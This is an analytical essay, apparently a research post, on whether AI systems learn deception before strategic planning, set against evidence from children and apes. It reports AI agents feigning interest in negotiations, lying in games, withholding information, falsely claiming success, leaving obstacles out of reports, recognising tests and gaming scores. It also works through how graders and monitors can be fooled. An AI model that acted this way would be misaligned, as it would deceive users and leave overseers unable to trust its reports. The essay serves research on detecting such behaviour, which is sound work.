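If language itself forces a certain order of learning, models and children should learn it in similar ways. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that they do, citing research in which models' internal representations matched linguistic features found in children's brains before they matched features found only in adults' brains. The review infers that the structure of language may constrain any learner. It also cites studies in which models asked to talk like children of different ages used more complex language for older children, but these studies show only that a trained model can imitate children.

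Word learning gives this idea less support. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict the age at which children learn them. The baseline prediction already used each word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class, and adding the models' order did not improve it by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

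The same study compared individual children's vocabularies with models trained on the language those children had heard. The models were slightly better than chance at telling which words a child could say, but word frequency alone was slightly better than the models. So when models and children learn words in a similar order, it may be mainly because both learn common words early. The pace also seems to differ, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026).

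The training text can also affect how far one ability develops ahead of another. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compared models trained on different kinds of language and measured how far their knowledge of verb meanings was ahead of their grammar. The lead was largest in models trained on speech to children. A model trained on conversation began with a similar lead, but its grammar later caught up faster. In models trained on written text, the two developed more closely together. The selection reading predicts this sort of effect, although the text changed only the size of the lead and did not reverse the order.

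In a third experiment, one kind of training helped with another. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained some models on formal derivations before ordinary text. These models then learned a range of basic skills faster and better than a model trained only on ordinary text. But that model learned too, and all four models in the experiment quickly reached about 80% on a grammar test. Early practice at deception might similarly help a model learn to plan.

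### Expert answers and infant mistakes

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, differ most strikingly from children's order. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 of these models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, grouped by Piaget's stages of child development. The models did better on abilities from later stages than on those from earlier ones. The table gives some scores for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time.

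| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Early | 88% | 53% |
| Seeing what others see | Middle | 92% | 43% |
| Understanding what others want | Late | 82% | 85% |
| Using tools | Late | 92% | 97% |

Li and colleagues also found that increasing model size improved most of the early abilities less than the late ones, and that scores on several early abilities correlated only weakly with scores on later ones. They conclude that models, unlike children, don't build later abilities on earlier ones.

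The reversal is less neat than the stages suggest. In their first year, infants begin to use supports to get objects and to work out what others want, so simple forms of two "late" abilities appear early. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in later models. Its 388 questions cover tasks such as following a line through a tangle or finding a matching shape. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 92.8% on a set of university-level questions about images, but only 49.7% on *BabyVision*, where adults scored 94.1%. In a comparison with 80 children, most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

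That gap has narrowed quickly. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision, or 85.6% when it could also run code. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9%. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that the weakness isn't built into this kind of model.

Some of the failures may also come from how models take in images. *ResVision* (2026) examined how a newer Qwen model counts objects in a row. The model divides an image into patches and encodes them before its language component processes them. A simple classifier trained on the encoded patches could recover the right count every time, but the model itself gave the right count only 27% of the time when each patch held one object, and never when patches held more.

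A model that fails an infant's task but passes a university exam may still have something like the infant's ability and be unable to show it in the test, so the result doesn't prove that it acquired the two abilities in reverse order. If it did, the training text is a likely explanation. People publish many exam questions with worked answers, but they rarely write that a ball is still there after it rolls behind a sofa.

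Either way, these results count against assuming that models develop abilities in the same order as humans. But they don't show that a skill can appear without its components, because a model may answer the exam questions without using the abilities children would need.

### Tests of deception and planning

None of these studies tested checkpoints for both deception and planning. Research on deception in language models has more often compared finished models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a study in which newer models did much better than older ones on false-belief and deception tasks. The researchers say this is to be expected of larger models trained on more text, because that text includes more examples of people deceiving others to get what they want. But newer models differ from older ones in size, training text and later training, so the comparison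 can't show what any model learned first.

The tasks in that study also made deception easier by stating where everything was and what the other character knew, and by giving the model a goal it could reach only by misleading someone. Passing shows that a model can work out which false statement will help, much as a child does in the first round of the cup game. It doesn't show that the model would look for an opportunity to deceive.

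When determining the order in which abilities emerge, what a model can do matters more than what it tends to do. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that models that readily deceive when instructed do not necessarily deceive when they only have an incentive. A test that relied on incentives alone could therefore conclude that the ability to deceive emerged later than it did.

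*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites work in which prompting models to reason step by step made some of them more deceptive. If that holds generally, it suggests that reasoning ahead helps models deceive, rather than that deceiving helps them reason ahead.

A direct test could use existing checkpoints. Researchers could turn the cup game into a story and see when a model begins to predict that a character who wants to keep the sweet will point to the empty cup. They could give the same checkpoints a route problem in which the shortest first step leads to a dead end. The stories and routes would have to be new, and both would need easier and harder versions, because a model will probably handle the simple version of either task before the hard version of the other. Even one model that solved the harder routes but failed the simplest lies would be strong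 evidence against dependency.

Such a test assumes that language models can plan, which is now hard to deny for the strongest systems, although some researchers used to deny it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists planning among the demands of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored about 0.5% when the games came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% in its standard set-up.

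The games also require exploration and adaptation, so the score isn't a pure measure of planning. It also doesn't show what prediction alone can produce, because developers train systems like this with rewards as well.

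## What does each reading predict for systems trained by reward?

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for lying, whereas text prediction rewards it for guessing what a liar will say next. In reinforcement learning, a person, another model or an automatic test scores the results of the model's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Natural selection works in a similar way, so the argument about payoffs among rival apes applies more directly to these systems than to models that only predict text.

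### How reward resembles selection

Biologists describe competition between inherited strategies with the replicator equation. If a share *x* of a population uses a strategy with fitness *f*, and average fitness is *f̄*, then in its simplest form

change in x = x × (f − f̄).

One simple kind of reinforcement learning follows the same equation. If a system takes an action with probability *p*, and the action earns an average reward *r*, then

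change in p = η × p × (r − r̄),

where *r̄* is the average reward across all its actions and *η* is the speed of learning. Whatever does better than average becomes more common.

Suppose a programming agent has failed at a task. It admits this 95% of the time, which earns a reward of 0.2 for partial progress, and falsely claims success the other 5%. A false claim earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 otherwise. If the grader believes 80% of false claims, they earn 0.8 on average. With *η* at 1, their share then rises from 5% to 8%, 12% and 19% over three updates. If the grader believes only 10% of them, they earn 0.1 on average, less than admitting failure, and become rarer. False claims earn more than admissions whenever the grader believes more than a fifth of them, even if the developers never meant to reward lying.

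Long tasks reward planning in a similar way. Suppose an agent without a plan gets each step right 90% of the time, and one with a plan gets each step right 98% of the time. Planning then raises the success rate by 15 percentage points on a two-step task, from 81% to 96%, and by 55 points on a 20-step task, from 12% to 67%.

But rewarding only the end of a very long task may teach an agent nothing. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. Developers may therefore have to reward shorter tasks or partial progress first, much as Lenski and colleagues' programs evolved the hardest operation only when simpler ones were also rewarded. If so, short plans should come before long ones whether or not the system ever deceives anyone.

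The comparison with selection has limits. Developers choose the rewards and can change them when they dislike the results, which makes training more like breeding than natural selection. Training also adjusts a single network that handles many tasks, so rewarding one skill can strengthen another that was not rewarded.

### Where the predictions differ

Both readings predict that long deceptive schemes come late, because they include both a lie and a plan. Their predictions differ for long plans that involve no deception.

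| Training | If planning depends on deception | If the order follows the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long solitary tasks with a reliable grader | The system can deceive crudely before it can make long plans | Long plans come first, and deception may never appear |
| Short games against a gullible opponent | Deception comes first | Deception comes first |
| Long tasks with a grader that false reports can fool | Deception comes first | Whichever pays sooner comes first |

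Only the first row separates the two readings clearly. The Sokoban agent described earlier comes close to that case, but its puzzle has no other players. To refute the dependency reading, researchers would need an agent that plans around others' responses and couldn't deceive even if it had the chance.

### Agents that learned to feign interest

Reward had produced deception in small language systems by 2017. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of items. Some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise", a tactic the researchers had not designed. The researchers also described deceit as a complex skill that children learn relatively late, whereas this comparison with apes and children usually assumes that deception comes before strategic planning.

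Suppose a hat is worth eight points to an agent and a ball is worth nothing. If the agent asks only for the hat, it has nothing to concede, but if it asks for both, it can give up the ball and its partner may give up the hat in return. Falsely claiming to want the ball helps only because of the concession a turn later, so the tactic combines a lie with a short plan, much as Santino combined deception with preparation when he hid stones.

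The agents had first learned to imitate human negotiators, who also bluff. They may therefore have already known how to feign interest, and learned through reward only that doing so was useful. The same uncertainty affects nearly all later research on language models.

### Does unprompted deception grow with reasoning?

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Samuel Taylor and Benjamin Bergen tested 18 language models on simple two-player games. In the main game, Matching Pennies, each player chooses A or B. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, then sent the other player a message in its own words before that player chose. The standard instructions did not mention deception. The researchers counted a message as misleading if it named the option the model had not chosen.

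They compared this game with versions that gave the models less reason to lie. In one, every outcome was worth zero points. In another, the other player had already chosen when the message arrived, so a lie could not affect the choice. Eleven of the 18 models misled more often in the main game than in the zero-point version, and 11 misled more often than when the message came too late. Only four misled significantly more than in a cooperative game, where both players could get their best result together. In the cooperative game, the models often promised the cooperative option and then chose the one that guaranteed them points, so they may have been playing safe.

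To find out whether models that reason better were more sensitive to incentives, Taylor and Bergen compared the increase in misleading messages when models could gain by lying with scores on two reasoning tests. Of the six correlations across 17 models, four were statistically significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. (The paper gives the p-value for the highest as 0.12, but a correlation of that size in 17 models corresponds to about 0.012, so a zero is probably missing.) None of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons, which would require a p-value below about 0.008. The evidence that unprompted deception grows with reasoning ability is therefore only suggestive.

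Qwen's "Thinking" model misled much more in the competitive game than the ordinary version did, and Magistral, which its developer trained for reasoning, misled much more than Mistral Small. The difference was largest where lying could help. Size alone doesn't seem to explain such differences, since deception followed no clear pattern across the Gemma 3 models, which differ mainly in size.

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, most of which involve no other person. If that training made the models better at recognizing when a lie would be useful, then planning helped deception rather than the other way around. But developers haven't published enough detail to show that it did, and reasoning models generally receive more training of every kind, which could also explain any improvement.

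The games also require little planning. A model only needs to recognize that the other player may believe the message, as a child does in the first round of the cup game. Even the highest rate of misleading messages, about 50%, is hard to interpret. A rational opponent can predict a player who always lies as easily as one who never does, so the best policy is to lie half the time. A model that didn't understand the game might also lie half the time, though it would be less likely to stop when lying became useless.

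### Planned silence and unplanned lies

*Four Bridges* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported unprompted deception in many other settings, including long simulations and games with hidden roles. Deception can also occur without open rivalry. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents in cooperative games lied about whether they would cooperate.

It is harder to tell whether an agent planned its lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counts an agent as lying if its action differs from what it announced, such as when it promises to catch five fish and then catches a different number. This would include an agent that changed its mind, so a judge also reads the agent's written reasoning and rates on a five-level scale how aware the agent seems of the deception.

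Earlier tests of this kind found that agents nearly always planned their deception in advance. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the tests themselves produced this result. They put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement, where they gathered resources and could send one another any message or none. The prompts gave each agent a goal through a story and did not mention strategy or deception.

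| | Agents with shared goals | Agents with competing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that deceived | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Premeditated to impulsive rounds | 1 to 4.23 | 4.01 to 1 |
| Premeditated share of these rounds | 19% | 80% |

Agents with shared goals deceived more than competing agents did, which is surprising if rivalry is the main reason to deceive. But competing agents often stopped talking and hoarded what they had. If they sent four messages for every ten from agents with shared goals, the agents with shared goals would send about three times as many deceptive messages, even though the two groups' rates of deception per message are fairly close.

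When agents planned to deceive, they mostly withheld information. Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. Fabrication became two to seven times as common late in the simulation, as the settlement's resources ran out.

The same model therefore deceived impulsively under one set of goals and mostly with a plan under another. This partly fits the selection reading, because circumstances determined which kind of deception appeared. But the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the results concern which abilities it used, not which it acquired first. A system fully capable of planning could have produced nearly all of the impulsive deception.

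### A model that finished more and reported less accurately

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived more than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately report what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said only that the model fell short in staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

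Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks. The payoff argument would easily explain this combination. If training rewards completed work and graders check the work more carefully than the agent's account of it, persistence and inaccurate reporting can increase together. But this is only a possible explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI still planned to look for the cause and to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Some of the inaccurate reports may also have been mistakes.

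OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

The security company Gray Swan tested how often models exploit a scoring flaw to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gaming a score isn't always deception, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them. Still, such a wide range among leading models suggests that how often a system cheats depends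 heavily on how its developer trained it, not just on how well it can plan.

### Why these models can't settle the order

Planning ability had grown quickly by the time researchers reported these deceptions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

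A long horizon is good evidence that a system can keep pursuing a goal, but it doesn't measure strategic planning directly. Sixteen hours of work may consist of many small steps, each with an error message or a test result to guide the next. Finding that one system works for hours and that another, or the same one, misleads its partners also doesn't show which ability developed first, because both are already present by the time anyone tests for them.

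Deception and planning were probably both present in some form before the first reward, because these models begin by learning from text that contains examples of each. In the learning equation above, an action that never occurs stays at zero, but one that already occurs 5% of the time can quickly become common. An increase in deception during reinforcement learning could therefore reflect a new ability or just more frequent use of an old one.

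Developers also train models to be honest. If deception appears first and this training then suppresses it, researchers who test the model later may find a competent planner that seems never to have deceived. If they start testing only after reinforcement learning, they could make the opposite mistake and miss an early period in which the model planned honestly. They would need to test checkpoints from the whole of training.

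### What counts as a warning

If strategic planning depends on deception, overseers can expect some warning. A system should be capable of clumsy lies before competent long-term schemes, and if it tries such lies, someone may notice. If selection pressure explains the order instead, a system could learn to plan well through honest work and begin to deceive only later, when deception starts to earn reward, so its first deception might already be part of a well-made plan.

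Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system can scheme competently, and testers look for clumsy deception and find none. Suppose also that half of the systems that can't scheme competently would pass this test. If clumsy deception has to come before competent scheming, and testers would have noticed the clumsy stage in 90% of the systems that can now scheme competently, passing the test reduces the chance from 10% to about 2%. If clumsy deception doesn't have to come first, and half of the systems that can scheme competently also pass, the chance stays at 10%.

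The first of these calculations assumes that the clumsy stage is visible. Dependency doesn't guarantee this, because the two abilities could appear together. The clumsy stage may also happen while a model is still learning to predict text, when nobody is watching for it. By the time the model acts on its own, it may already lie as well as the people whose writing it learned from.

Training can also remove most of the evidence of deception while leaving much of the deception in place. Suppose a system tells 50 clumsy lies and 50 skilled ones, and graders catch 90% of the clumsy lies and 10% of the skilled ones, for a total of 50. If penalties eliminate only the clumsy lies, graders will catch five. Detected lies will have fallen by 90%, but half of the lies will remain.

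The pessimistic conclusion on the other side also has a good answer. Even if honest planning can develop without deception, a long deceptive scheme still includes individual lies, so a system that can carry out the scheme can also tell a single lie. Graders are fallible in most kinds of training, so small lies will often earn reward. It would therefore be somewhat reassuring if a system had many chances to earn reward by telling small lies and took none. Developers can also ask the system directly to deceive someone, which tests the ability regardless of the system's history.

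How reassuring this is depends on whether the model could have gained by lying. As *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* points out, a game in which no lie would benefit the model can't produce strategic lies, whatever the model is like. A capable planner might also pass up small lies to protect a larger one. The child who gives nine honest hints and lies in the tenth round, when the prize is worth 20 sweets, has a perfect record until then. If a system can recognise tests, its developers can't easily rule out this strategy by testing it more.

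Overseers would do better to compare what a system knew with what it reported than to count its false statements. In the simulation by Shi and colleagues, a monitor that read only messages would have missed most of the planned deception. Comparing knowledge with reports would also catch a working agent that leaves a known obstacle out of its report. This comparison is useful on either reading because it doesn't depend on the system having deceived clumsily first.

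### An experiment with agents that have never read anything

Taylor and Bergen suggest changing models' training data in controlled ways to find out which phase of training matters. To tell the two readings apart, researchers should start with small networks that have learned nothing from human text. They could then control exactly when each ability starts to be rewarded.

Each network would learn two games. The planning game would be a board game like the one proposed earlier for children, with positions that require looking ahead one, three, five or ten moves. The deception game would be the cup game.

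All the agents would first play a cooperative version of the cup game, in which the agent and its partner both win if the partner finds the sweet. This would teach them the rules, so if they later failed to deceive, it wouldn't simply be because they couldn't tell the cups apart. The researchers would then divide the agents into four groups and give each group the same amount of training.

| Group | First stage | Second stage |
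|---|---|---|
| Planning first | Board game | Competitive cup game |
| Deception first | Competitive cup game | Board game |
| Honest prediction first | Cooperative game that requires predicting a partner | Board game |
| Both at once | Both games | Both games |

The most important group is the one that learns to plan first. At regular intervals, researchers would copy each agent and let the copy play the competitive cup game while the original continued with the board game, so that the copy's rewards never affected the original. Suppose an agent can already plan ten moves ahead, but its copy takes as long to start misleading its opponent as an agent that has never seen the board game. Then the original almost certainly couldn't deceive when it learned to plan, which would reverse the order that seems to hold in apes and children.

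The dependency reading predicts that agents in the planning-first group will either fail at the longer positions or deceive readily as soon as they have a reason. The selection reading predicts that many will plan well but learn to deceive no faster than beginners. If planners do learn faster, the copies tested earlier in training would show whether that advantage appeared before or after long planning.

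The groups that start with deception or honest prediction would test for weaker relations. If agents that have learned to deceive then learn the board game faster than the planning-first group did, deception may help agents learn to plan. But if practicing honest prediction helps just as much, the benefit probably comes from learning to anticipate another agent, which both games require.

Each group should include many networks with different random starting points. If none of 30 planning-first agents produced an inversion, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, because at that rate there is about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that none of the 30 would produce one. Any inversion would have to recur when the researchers repeated the run, and the copies would need enough time to explore the cup game.

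A defender of dependency could object that a small network might plan by some method that children, apes and language models don't use. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiment with small language models trained on invented stories, some full of honest plans and others full of tricks, before giving them the same rewards. These models would be more like the systems that developers release, but researchers would have less control over what they learn, because even a story about honest people who hold different beliefs could teach a model part of what it needs to lie.
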